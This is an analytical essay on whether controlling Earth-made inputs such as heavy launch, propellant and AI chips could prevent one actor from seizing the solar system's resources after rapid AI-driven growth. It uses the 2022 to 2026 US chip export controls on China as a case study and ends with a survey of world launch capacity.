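# Controlling launch, chips and other Earth-made inputs to prevent a unilateral seizure of space resources

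## What a seizure of space resources would be, and why control on Earth might prevent it

Space resources are the energy, materials and useful orbits beyond Earth, such as sunlight, metals in asteroids and water ice near the Moon's poles. People use very little of this today. Almost everything people operate in space is a satellite that was built on Earth, launched by rocket and used to serve customers on the ground. Some writers on advanced AI expect that to change quickly once machines can do most research and manufacturing. They worry that one state or company could then take so much of the solar system's energy and material that nobody else could ever catch up.

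Until factories in space can build and repair themselves, they depend on rockets, launch sites, propellant, electronics and computing power from Earth. The suppliers can refuse to provide these, which might prevent a seizure of space resources. Whether a refusal would work is mostly a question of engineering and politics, while its desirability depends on how valuable the resources are and what would count as seizing them.

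### The size of the prize

Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. This share is πR² ÷ 4πd², where R is Earth's radius (about 6,370 km) and d is its distance from the Sun (about 150 million km). In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that humans produce energy equal to only about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. (They mistakenly give Earth's share of the Sun's light as "two-billionths", which is about four times too large.) Energy use could therefore grow about ten-thousandfold before it matched all the sunlight falling on Earth, and then another two-billionfold before it matched the Sun's output. A Dyson swarm, which is a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, could matter even if it were far from complete. One that caught a thousandth of the Sun's light would take in about two million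 times as much as Earth does.

William MacAskill, a philosopher, and Fin Moorhouse, who works on space governance, expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. In their scenario, robots then replace human workers in factories, including the factories that make robots, and output doubles every few years or even every few months. Launch gets cheaper and robotic mining becomes profitable. A country or company that is ahead, perhaps only slightly and briefly, can use its lead to take asteroids, lunar ground and sunlight, and it still holds them after its rivals learn to do the same things. MacAskill and Moorhouse stress that the leader could come to dominate everyone else without fighting anyone, and even without making any other country poorer in absolute terms.

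The argument's precedent is Russia, which grew from a modest tsardom in the mid-1500s to an empire with 50 times the territory by 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours. The modern Russian state still owes much of its power to that land. This is decent evidence that holdings can outlast the advantage that won them, but weaker evidence for the rest of the argument. Russia took inhabited land by force, not peacefully, and the territory never put it beyond the reach of its rivals. Spain also used a lead in ships and guns to win an enormous empire, and lost nearly all of it. The difference in space would have to be the relative size of the gain, since no empire on Earth ever had the chance to take a billion times what everyone else held.

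### What counts as a seizure

A unilateral seizure is one state, company or group taking a dominant share of off-world resources without the agreement of others. "Off-world" means anywhere beyond Earth, including in orbit, on the Moon, on asteroids and around the Sun. "Dominant" is hard to define, but one workable definition is a share so large that everyone else could no longer catch up using the resources still within their reach. A seizure need not be illegal or violent.

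A firm that mines one asteroid, even alone and without anyone's permission, has not seized space resources, because astronomers know of more than a million asteroids and its rivals can go to another. But such mining could be the start of a seizure. Jordan Stone, who works on space governance and has written about it on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that if a large mining industry exists before very capable AI arrives, the few who own the equipment could use it to grow much faster as soon as the AI is good enough.

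A company that fills an orbital band with satellites comes closer to seizing space resources. Low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 km, is already crowded. Brookings' *AI drives new opportunities and risks in space* reports about 15,000 satellites in orbit and a projected 100,000 in 2030. When SpaceX went public in June 2026, Elon Musk announced plans to launch 100,000 satellites, which Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026) contrasts with the older legal description of space as "the province of all mankind". One company could plausibly take most of the good places in a band, and latecomers would suffer for it. But a band holds only a small part of the resources in space. A shell of collectors 2,000 km up, covering the whole planet, would catch less than twice the sunlight that Earth does, which is under a billionth of the Sun's output, and there is nothing to mine at that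 height. By the definition, this is a monopoly over one scarce resource, and it matters for a seizure chiefly if the monopolist can use it to stop others from travelling beyond the band.

The hard case is a state that lands a seed factory on the Moon, meaning a first set of equipment that it intends to grow into a larger industry using local material. At landing, the state holds only a few tonnes of machinery and a small area of ground. If the factory copies itself, and its copies do the same, the holding may become dominant without any later step that looks different in kind from the landing. It makes sense to count the landing as an attempted seizure if the state intends open-ended growth, has no agreement with others about where the growth stops, and has the means to carry it through. Judged only by its present holdings, the state would seem harmless until it was too late to respond. Intent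 is difficult to see from outside, however, and a research base and a seed factory might look much the same for years.

Even a base with no such ambitions can secure more than the ground it occupies. *The Long View* (2026), a bulletin from the Washington advocacy group FDD Action, argues that whoever sets up first near lunar ice might control it in practice, because the Outer Space Treaty prohibits interference with others' activities even though it bars countries from claiming the ground. This slightly overstates the treaty, which requires countries to show due regard for others and to consult them before causing harmful interference, but the practical concern remains. *New space race*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, also counts influence over later access and resource use among the benefits of arriving first.

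Last, suppose a coalition expands by treaty. Whether this is a seizure depends on whether the parties who stand to be shut out have agreed. If the treaty is open to all and the states left with smaller shares have accepted them, there is no seizure, even if the coalition ends up holding nearly everything. But if the coalition consists of the United States and its allies, and China has signed nothing, the treaty binds only the members, and the coalition is a single group acting unilaterally towards everyone else.

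### What the law leaves open

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, which came into force in 1967, bars "national appropriation" of outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, by claim of sovereignty, use or occupation, or any other means. It does not mention ore that someone has already mined and removed.

Diplomats tried to fill that gap with the Moon Agreement of 1979, which had fairly demanding rules on natural resources, but it failed to attract the biggest space powers, according to *Space governance*, an overview by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Governments then began writing their own rules. A US law of 2015 gives American citizens and companies property rights in the space resources they obtain. Luxembourg passed a law on space resources in 2017, and the United Arab Emirates followed in 2023. The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States launched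 in 2020 and more than 40 countries have signed, treat extraction as compatible with Article II. Extraction is usually compared to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch even though nobody owns the water. China and Russia have announced a joint lunar programme with a rival framework. A United Nations working group is also considering space resources, but 80,000 Hours describes it as "slow moving".

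None of these national laws sets an amount at which lawful extraction becomes forbidden appropriation, and this is the gap that matters for a seizure. A company could take an asteroid apart and own all of the material without ever claiming to own the asteroid. Sunlight is even easier to take legally, because a collector orbiting the Sun can gather energy without claiming any territory. An actor could therefore get most of the way to dominance through steps its own government considers legal, and end up with something very like what Article II exists to prevent.

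Marcuzzi and Terzi (2026), in *Outsourcing the final frontier*, compare SpaceX and its peers with the European East India Companies, which governments chartered to trade on distant frontiers. They use the history of those companies and data on today's launch market to argue that frontier firms gain concentrated market power, exploit legal ambiguity and blur the line between public and private. The English company set out to trade and ended up governing much of India. The analogy is loose, since the Outer Space Treaty makes states answerable for what their companies do in space, but it suggests that a seizure of space resources could develop without anyone having decided on one at the start.

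MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that other countries would be more likely to step in, while they still could, if an exclusive grab plainly broke international law. As things stand, a government that wanted to cut off a rival's supplies would first have to persuade its allies that the rival was doing something wrong. The restrictions on "offworld resource grabs" in *How to make the future better* would, among other things, make those allies easier to persuade.

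### The argument for control from Earth

The case for using Earth-made inputs to prevent a seizure rests on five premises.

1. The prize is decisive. Whoever holds most of the solar system's energy and material can outproduce everyone else, and so outmatch them.
2. An early lead lasts. Those who start later cannot catch up, or can be kept from catching up.
3. Off-world industry first depends on Earth. Its closure, the fraction by mass of its own growth and repair that it can make from local material, starts near zero, and a supply cut still hurts until it passes some threshold of self-sufficiency.
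4. Somebody can withhold the inputs it needs.
5. Others would act in time.

The argument needs all four premises. The prize and the lasting lead would be reasons to prevent a seizure, while dependence on Earth and the power to refuse supplies would make prevention possible. Later sections test the last three premises.

The second and fifth premises are also in tension. If leads in space last because growth compounds, the same compounding leaves others less time to respond. In Stone's model of the early growth of a Dyson swarm, the first mover's collecting area is about 80 times its starting size after four years. A rival who noticed then would have to spend $40 billion to match an opening investment of $500 million. These figures make the second premise look strong and the fifth look doubtful. But they are uncertain, because Stone adapted a 2013 paper on dismantling Mercury to build a swarm,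 changed several of its assumptions, and has not published the result, partly from unease about advertising how easy such a project might be.

A lead might also last for reasons other than compounding. Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed several in a November 2026 podcast from *ForeWord*, the newsletter of Forethought, a research group that studies rapid AI progress: scarce orbital slots, more chances to test and improve designs, experience with space robotics, and mass already in space that doesn't have to be launched again. These are ordinary industrial advantages that would help a leader but wouldn't make it impossible for others to catch up.

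The leader might also stop others from following it into space. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* considers an actor that deliberately litters the orbits around Earth so that nobody else can launch through them, and then enforces its head start. Moorhouse doubts that debris could do this. Rockets carry little shielding because collisions are so unlikely, and Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* notes that better shielding would make them much harder to knock out, though it would add a large but manageable amount of weight. Moorhouse leaves open the possibility that a better method of blocking launches exists. The second premise is therefore plausible but unproven, and its best support is compounding growth.

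### Whether Earth settles the contest first

One objection to both opening premises is that the contest for dominance might end on Earth, before anyone has much industry in space, and the winner would then get the solar system.

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson examines whether a country could gain a "decisive strategic advantage" just by growing. The term is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, and it means a lead large enough to permit complete world domination. Under ordinary exponential growth a country could not, because two economies with outputs of 60 and 40 that grow at the same rate keep the same ratio. But if AI and robots do all the work, output can buy more labour, which makes more output, and the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. Davidson models this as Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is an economy's starting output,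 t is time and k is a constant. Output in this formula becomes infinite when kY₀t reaches 1, so no real economy could follow it to the end, but the larger economy gets there first. If the two economies start at 60 and 40 and don't trade with each other, the larger has about 86% of their combined output when its kY₀t reaches 0.9, and 98% when it reaches 0.99.

A country trying to outgrow the rest of the world faces several obstacles. If the other countries trade with each other, the leader needs more than half of world output before it can pull away, and the United States has about a quarter. Other countries can also copy the leader's technology. Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* treats this spread of technology as the most serious obstacle, and concludes that a leader could probably succeed only through a concerted effort to stop others from getting its inventions.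 A commenter on the LessWrong version thought the obstacle would shrink once AIs do the research, because no human employees would be left to leak or spy. On that view, even a small nation with a long enough head start could outgrow everyone, unless others attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. Controlling Earth-made inputs would be a way to impose such an embargo.

Space plays a secondary role in Davidson's argument. If a country with 60% of world output can take only 60% of the solar system's resources, expanding into space doesn't make it dominant. Expansion can, however, make an existing lead permanent. If a country has 90% of world output, its rivals might otherwise catch up once technology stops improving, but not if it has already taken 90% of those resources. A modest lead would turn into dominance in space only if the race for space is winner-takes-all, and Davidson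 leaves open whether it is.

Stone gives space a larger role. He divides the contest for the long-term future into three stages: control of Earth, through AI or self-replicating machines; control of the solar system, through a Dyson swarm; and control of the galaxy, through settlement of other stars. Each later stage begins only if nobody has won the one before. Davidson replied that Earth has so much room for growth that someone would probably gain a decisive lead without going to space, in which case it was unclear how much the solar-system stage added. Stone agreed that the two accounts were similar but said space might still matter, because an actor could block others' access, reach resources first and defend them, or start an industrial explosion in space that gives it an advantage later, when growth on Earth slows.

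The energy figures partly support each of them. Energy use could double about thirteen times before it equalled all the sunlight that falls on Earth. At one doubling a year, the pace Davidson once guessed for physical capital after human-level AI, growth on Earth could continue for more than a decade, which is ample time for one country to leave the others behind. But heat would limit growth sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fusion plants producing half as much power as the sunlight reaching Earth would warm the planet by tens of degrees. Collecting energy around the Sun would allow about thirty-one more doublings, and a country that had fallen behind on Earth would have strong reason to pursue them.

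In reply to another commenter, Stone argued that a weaker power could do that, given a huge investment or a head start. It would help if the power already had mines and factories in space, or if its rivals were too busy competing for survival on Earth to spend on anything so distant. A secret start is less plausible, because most of the necessary technology does not exist and developing it would take an effort larger than the Apollo programme, which would be difficult to hide.

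Stone's rough guess is that the contest on Earth determines about 70% of the long-term future, the contest for the solar system about 30%, and the contest for the stars almost none. No calculation supports these figures, and the 30% is not the probability that somebody seizes the solar system. Stone has also written that the solar-system stage might turn out "not mattering very much". Davidson's view that Earth comes first is also a personal guess, and Davidson says it might be wrong.

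This disagreement matters because control over inputs can prevent a seizure only while several powers remain and the would-be seizer needs something that another of them makes. A country that had already won on Earth would own the rockets and the chip factories, so no other power could withhold them. Davidson's own discussion gives some reason to expect a period in which control could work, since no country today can produce every essential good by itself. Davidson's example is advanced chips, which are made in many distinct steps in different parts of the world.

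## What makes an input a chokepoint: the example of AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to slow China's AI industry by stopping companies from selling it the best chips. The attempt is recent, large and closely measured, so it is a good case for working out what control over an input depends on and how long it can last.

### Chokepoints, bottlenecks, monopolies and bans

A chokepoint is an input that an activity cannot do without, that few parties supply, and that those parties can withhold. The company or state that controls access is its holder. The word traditionally meant a narrow sea passage such as the Strait of Hormuz, but Wilson Center's *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power* extends it to concentrations of production, capital and data. A Goldman Sachs dialogue defines chokepoints as areas that one country dominates and that have few or no substitutes. The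 power to withhold is a separate condition because even a dominant supplier may have no practical way to keep its product from a particular buyer.

A bottleneck is a scarce input that nobody can withhold. Electricity is a bottleneck for many AI companies, because chips are useless until they have power. But no supplier could cut a company off entirely, since the company could build in another region or install its own generators.

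Even a monopoly's customers may have substitutes. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, came close to a monopoly in the early 2020s, with over 90% of the market for graphics processors in data centres. But Google and Amazon had designed their own AI chips, so if Nvidia had refused to sell to Google, Google would have been harmed but able to continue.

A legal prohibition stops a determined buyer only if the people who control the supply obey it. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, and failed because anyone who had read the method could use it. The ban on selling AI chips to China is easier to enforce because only a few companies make the chips, and the US government and its allies can punish them. It is much harder to enforce inside China, where reselling a smuggled chip is legal.

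A holder's power also depends on its share of supply. *A Theory of Economic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) finds that a country's power grows disproportionately as it approaches control of the entire supply of an input. Arithmetic helps explain this, since a rise in the holder's share from 90% to 99% cuts everyone else's share tenfold, from 10% to 1%. For the same reason, even a fairly small alternative source helps the target, and Clayton and colleagues estimate that countries could gain much of the security they want by diversifying a few key inputs.

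### Four properties of computing power

Compute governance means steering AI development by tracking, allocating or restricting the advanced chips it runs on. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power is more feasible to govern than the other inputs to AI because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain.

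Training a leading AI model is detectable because it takes tens of thousands of chips, which use a lot of power. Amazon's cloud business announced one machine with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which draw about 10 kilowatts for every eight, or more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Buildings that large need permits and large grid connections, and most are easy to spot in satellite images, though an owner might still put one underground or inside another industrial plant. Even after finding a data centre, an observer can't see which programs it is running unless the operator reports them.

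Excludability means the supplier can deny the input to a chosen user. Whoever has the chips can disconnect anyone else, and two users can't have the same computing power at the same moment. Data and algorithms are less excludable, because a copy costs almost nothing and nobody can recall it once it has spread.

Chips are also easy to quantify. Officials can count them and rate each by its speed, memory and connections to other chips, so a government can set a ceiling on what a buyer may have instead of choosing between free sale and a total ban. Compare the talent of researchers, which is very hard to measure. (Citation counts are a poor guide.)

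The concentrated supply chain makes the other properties more useful, since officials have only a few companies to watch. Sastry and colleagues rate computing power "high" on all four properties, and data, algorithms and talent "high" on none. These ratings are subjective, but they seem about right.

Excludability and concentration match two parts of the definition of a chokepoint, the power to withhold and the small number of suppliers. Detectability and quantifiability let the holder check whether a refusal is working. None of the four properties concerns whether the target needs the input. Sastry and colleagues argue for that need separately, pointing to the gains that developers get from using more computing power. They also say that better algorithms, dangerous models that run on few chips, and targets' efforts to build their own supply chains could weaken the need.

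### From lithography machines to finished chips

These properties are strongest near the start of the supply chain. Chipmakers print the finest features on silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes. The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop. One of these machines weighs 165 tons, so a seller can count every unit and smuggling one would be very difficult. However, older machines can partly substitute for EUV. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, uses them to expose the same silicon many times, which is slow and costly but yields fairly advanced chips.

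Fabrication is nearly as concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from a research group that tracks trends in AI, TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. If TSMC refused to supply AI chips, it would affect Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD at once, even though they compete with one another. But TSMC's products have reached a customer it was supposed to refuse. US controls restrict access to TSMC for Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, yet a teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025 found processors that TSMC had made.

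Each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and keep it supplied with data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it. If one of these companies refused to sell, it would achieve little unless the other two also refused. The stacks are also small, so they are much easier to hoard or smuggle than a lithography machine.

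Design is the hardest stage to withhold, because a design is information. By late 2025 Nvidia's chips provided over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use, but Huawei has its own designs and mainly lacks the factories and memory to match Nvidia's output.

The supply chain also shows how a bottleneck can differ from a chokepoint. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* identifies advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, as the main constraint on production in late 2024 and early 2025. By late 2025 memory was perhaps the tightest constraint, but the companies able to refuse supply were the same. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest chip designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. Most of those wafers went into other products, so an AI company with enough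 money could hope to outbid another buyer for them, but not if TSMC refused to deal with it at all.

No single country controls the whole AI chip supply chain, so the United States needs Dutch and Japanese toolmakers, TSMC and South Korean memory companies to go along with its policy. In testimony to Congress, McGuire (2025) called for China-wide controls on chipmaking equipment and for closing the gaps between American and allied rules. A bipartisan Senate bill introduced in April 2026 had much the same aim. FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026) singles out the Netherlands and Japan as the partners whose rules the bill would try to align.

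### Continuing need

Those four properties describe how well a holder can refuse to supply an input. A fifth test is whether the target has a continuing need for it, because a refusal has little effect once the target has all it needs.

Chips keep working after their maker stops selling them, but they fall behind. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Since 2024, the computing capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has doubled about every nine months. If the world's total capacity kept growing at that pace, a country that held a tenth of it and received no more chips would hold about 0.6% three years later, even if none of its chips failed.

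A country needs a constant supply of new chips to match its rivals, but it can keep running its present models without them until the hardware wears out. The same distinction would matter for an industry in space, because a cut in supplies might leave it unable to repair itself or might only slow its growth.

A target can postpone its need for new supplies of a controlled input by stockpiling it. Before US controls on high-bandwidth memory took effect in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks, enough for roughly one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, which would be a delay of about two years. A holder that announces its controls in advance, or tightens them in small steps, gives the target time to stockpile.

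Domestic production can permanently remove the need for imports. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and that Huawei's AI processors would need at most 20,000 of them. Chinese memory production is further behind. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, but that only about 240,000 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. It expects another 750,000 to use slower memory that Chinese factories can already supply in quantity, and the rest to depend on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory.

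### The controls from 2022 to 2026

Before 2018, American companies could sell China a wide range of chips and chipmaking tools. The first restrictions targeted chipmaking equipment and particular companies, including Huawei, which the Commerce Department put on its trade blacklist in 2019. In October 2022 the department restricted all chips above certain performance levels, and it tightened the rules a year later. Even so, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists many inputs that China could still get, including less advanced manufacturing technology, materials, open-source research and computing power supplied by third parties.

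Policy became much less steady in 2025. A rule that took effect that January required licences for advanced chips worldwide (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). The new administration soon announced that it would neither enforce nor keep the rule. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) recounts that in April the administration halted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, and allowed them again three months later. China then restricted imports of the H20.

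In December 2025 President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip. In return, Nvidia would pay the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Under a rule that followed in January 2026, described in Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, officials would consider applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming refusal, and sellers had to show that American buyers had enough chips. According to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026), the licensed chips were still not being shipped in September 2026.

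Chinese companies had been renting chips abroad. In guidance dated May 2026, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, told exporters that they still needed licences to supply advanced chips to companies with headquarters or parents in China. The guidance did not cover every data centre with Chinese customers. A tougher rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), it requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts US companies that run data centres there. Overseas data centres that already supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies must get a US licence within 90 days to continue, or they may face restrictions on future exports. The rule also formally repealed the worldwide licensing rule of January 2025. During the long period when that earlier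 rule existed but was not enforced, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies use.

The administration was divided. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore company under scrutiny for possibly diverting chips to China, but that the Commerce Department, which was in charge of the decision, had not. (Megaspeed says it complies with US export rules.) The Treasury and the National Security Council, not Commerce, wrote the November rule. Nvidia, whose chips the rules restrict, had lobbied hard for sales to China. So several agencies and a company with different interests held this chokepoint, and how strong the control was depended on which of them was winning.

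### Effects on Chinese computing power

China has far less AI computing power than the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of what the world has added since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%, including the chips that China makes for itself. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrives at a somewhat larger figure, partly because it includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Its estimate is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, against about 20 million worldwide. (An H100-equivalent is as much computing power as one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022.)

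Chinese production has not closed the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million, which puts Huawei below 4% of Nvidia's output. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, that share might stay around 1% through 2028. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12% to 18% of Nvidia's in 2028. Software quality matters too. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but couldn't finish and went back to Nvidia.

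Smuggling has offset part of the shortage, but estimates of its scale vary widely. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which covers the period through 2025, combines an estimate that starts from indictments and press investigations of diverted chips with one that starts from the number of dealers in China and how much each sells. The alleged cases alone total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about half of them from a single prosecution involving the server maker Supermicro. The combined central estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That central estimate would be about a third of all the computing power in China.

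That range is wide mostly because the share of smuggling that gets detected is a guess. Epoch AI assumes it is somewhere between 10% and 80%, and nobody has good evidence for a narrower range. Trade statistics provide some independent support. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Large data centres have therefore been easier to detect than the chips inside them. A satellite can find a building that uses as much power as a town, but somebody can still smuggle a crate of servers out of a warehouse in Malaysia. Renting may now be a larger gap in the controls than smuggling. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented overseas data centres and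 7% from smuggling, as The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports.

### The dispute over whether the controls worked

Supporters of the controls point to the gap between American and Chinese chips in quantity and quality. In a piece published by the Hudson Institute, Feith finds that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times more powerful than Huawei's, and cites an estimate that Huawei will make only 1% to 2% as much advanced computing capacity as the United States in 2026. The restrictions on equipment probably explain much of this gap. Without the most advanced lithography machines, SMIC can't match TSMC's density, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a roughly twofold advantage through 2030.

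Critics reply that the controls have achieved little of their purpose and have pushed China to become independent. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* judges that progress towards constraining Chinese AI and chips "has been limited" and that the controls have clearly accelerated Beijing's drive for self-reliance. Chinese experts make the same point in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026). One plausible mechanism is that Chinese AI companies that can't get enough Nvidia chips have to use Huawei's, and so find the faults that Huawei must fix.

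Some critics conclude that the United States should sell China more chips to take customers away from Huawei. The Institute for Progress answers that Huawei already can't meet demand because of the controls on equipment, and that Beijing would preserve some demand for domestic chips whatever Washington allowed. The H20 episode supports the second point, since Beijing restricted sales when Washington reopened them. But earlier American controls may be the reason Beijing no longer trusts American supply. The size of this effect is very uncertain because nobody can observe what China would have done if it had always been free to buy chips.

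Part of the disagreement is about what the controls were for. They have probably worked quite well if the aim was to limit computing power inside China, despite serious leaks, but not if it was to keep Chinese AI from succeeding commercially. FDD Action (2026) puts Chinese models' share of the world's AI use, measured by the amount of text processed, at about 1% in 2025 and about 30% in 2026. Widespread use doesn't prove that these models are the most capable, but it shows that a company with few chips can still compete for customers. Congress has not settled whether the controls work either. In April 2026, a House committee advanced a bill that would order an official report on the question, according to the AIP's *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026* (2026) page.

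The controls also exposed the United States to retaliation, because China has its own chokepoints. China makes 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in chips and military equipment. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium and some other minerals to the United States in response to the chip controls. Chinese export controls helped make Washington back down in the trade war of 2025, according to The Straits Times, and China then suspended the gallium ban as part of a truce. Beijing extended the suspension in November 2026, so it can still reinstate the ban if Washington escalates.

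The AI chip example is moderately encouraging for anyone hoping to stop a seizure of space resources. Control over a real chokepoint kept China, a large and determined country, well behind for four years, and may do so for several more. But it slowed China without stopping it, and the control wavered whenever the holder's priorities changed.

### The five tests as questions about space

A space industry would depend on several inputs from Earth that might be chokepoints. One is heavy launch, meaning rockets that can put tens of tonnes or more into low Earth orbit in one flight. Others are launch sites, propellant, AI compute and radiation-hardened chips, which can withstand the radiation in space. The answers to the questions below may differ between targets, since a country that makes an input itself can ignore a refusal to supply it.

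| Input | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Concentrated supply | Continuing need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy launch | Can outsiders see each launch and tell what it carries? | Who can refuse a customer, and can anyone refuse the rocket's owner? | Can outsiders measure the tonnes that each party sends up? | How many parties could carry the cargo, and how soon could others? | How many flights does the project need after the first equipment arrives? |
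| Launch sites | Could anyone prepare a suitable site in secret? | Who can close a site to one user, and could that user move? | Can a government cap flights or tonnage and check the total? | How many sites can handle rockets of this size? | How long must the project keep launching from Earth? |
| Propellant | Can outsiders trace enough propellant for a large campaign? | Can suppliers refuse, or could the launch company make its own? | Can inspectors match the tonnes produced to the flights made? | How many plants can supply the right kind in bulk? | When could off-world plants replace supplies from Earth? |
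| Radiation-hardened chips | Can outsiders trace small shipments to their final users? | Can makers stop resale, and would ordinary chips do instead? | Can officials count the chips and rate their resistance to radiation? | How many factories can make them? | How often must the project replace chips that fail? |
| AI compute | Can outsiders find the chips that are doing the work? | Can anyone cut off a user who already has the chips? | Can officials set a limit in chips or operations and verify it? | How much of the supply is beyond the holder's reach? | Would the project stall without new chips, or carry on with old ones? |

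## Heavy launch capacity

Every machine that leaves Earth leaves on a rocket, so heavy launch is the natural input to test first. To stay in low Earth orbit, an object has to travel sideways at nearly 8 km per second. Balloons and aircraft can carry cargo high but not nearly fast enough, and nobody has built a space elevator or a gun that can put cargo into orbit.

Reaching that speed takes a lot of propellant. The rocket equation gives the ratio of a rocket's starting mass to its final mass as e^(Δv/v), where Δv is the change in speed it needs and v is the speed of its exhaust. Reaching orbit takes a Δv of about 9.4 km per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance, and a methane engine's exhaust leaves at about 3.5 km per second. The ratio is then almost 15, so propellant would make up about 93% of a single-stage rocket's starting mass. Dropping the lower stage on the way up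 reduces the propellant needed, but SpaceX's Starship still needs about 4,500 tonnes of it to carry 150 tonnes of cargo, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026).

Getting from low Earth orbit to the Moon's surface takes a further velocity change of about 6 km per second. Each tonne landed, including the lander itself, therefore requires about five tonnes in low Earth orbit. This makes mass in low Earth orbit a good common measure of how much equipment someone can send anywhere beyond Earth.

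Suppose a government wants to launch 10,000 tonnes into space. Launch costs had fallen to about $1,500 per kilogram by 2021, according to *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (Stanford University, 2026). At that rate the launches would cost $15 billion, which a large government could pay. But all the world's rockets together carried only about 2,700 tonnes of spacecraft in 2025, so the launches would take nearly four years even if the government used all of that capacity. With rockets that carry 150 tonnes each, it would need 67 flights. A rich state is therefore more likely to be limited by the number of flights available than by money, while the cost per kilogram matters more to a company that has to earn back its investment.

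### Who carries the world's cargo

SpaceX carried about four-fifths of the mass that reached orbit in 2025. The 2025 figures in the table come from BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches 2025 Year in Review*. The 2026 figures to late September come from *Satellite statistics* on Jonathan's Space Pages, which the astronomer Jonathan McDowell maintains. Those to mid-November come from Kadoa's *SpaceX has launched more mass than the rest of the world combined* (2026), which uses McDowell's catalogue.

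| Measure | World | Largest share | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launches by country, 2025 | 325 | United States, 193 (59%) | China, 93 (29%) |
| Tonnes by launch provider, 2025 | 2,712 | SpaceX, 2,225 (82%) | CASC, China's main state contractor, 262 (10%) |
| Launch attempts by country, to late September 2026 | 226 | United States, 121 (54%) | All others, 105 (46%) |
| Tonnes by satellite owner's country, to late September 2026 | 2,121 | United States, 1,811 (85%) | China, 215 (10%) |
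| Tonnes by launch provider, to 14 November 2026 | About 2,200 | SpaceX, 1,683 (77%) | All others, about 510 (23%) |

These counts use different methods, so their totals don't match exactly, but they show a similar concentration. Counting launches greatly understates it. China made nearly a third of the launches in 2025, but CASC carried only a tenth of the mass.

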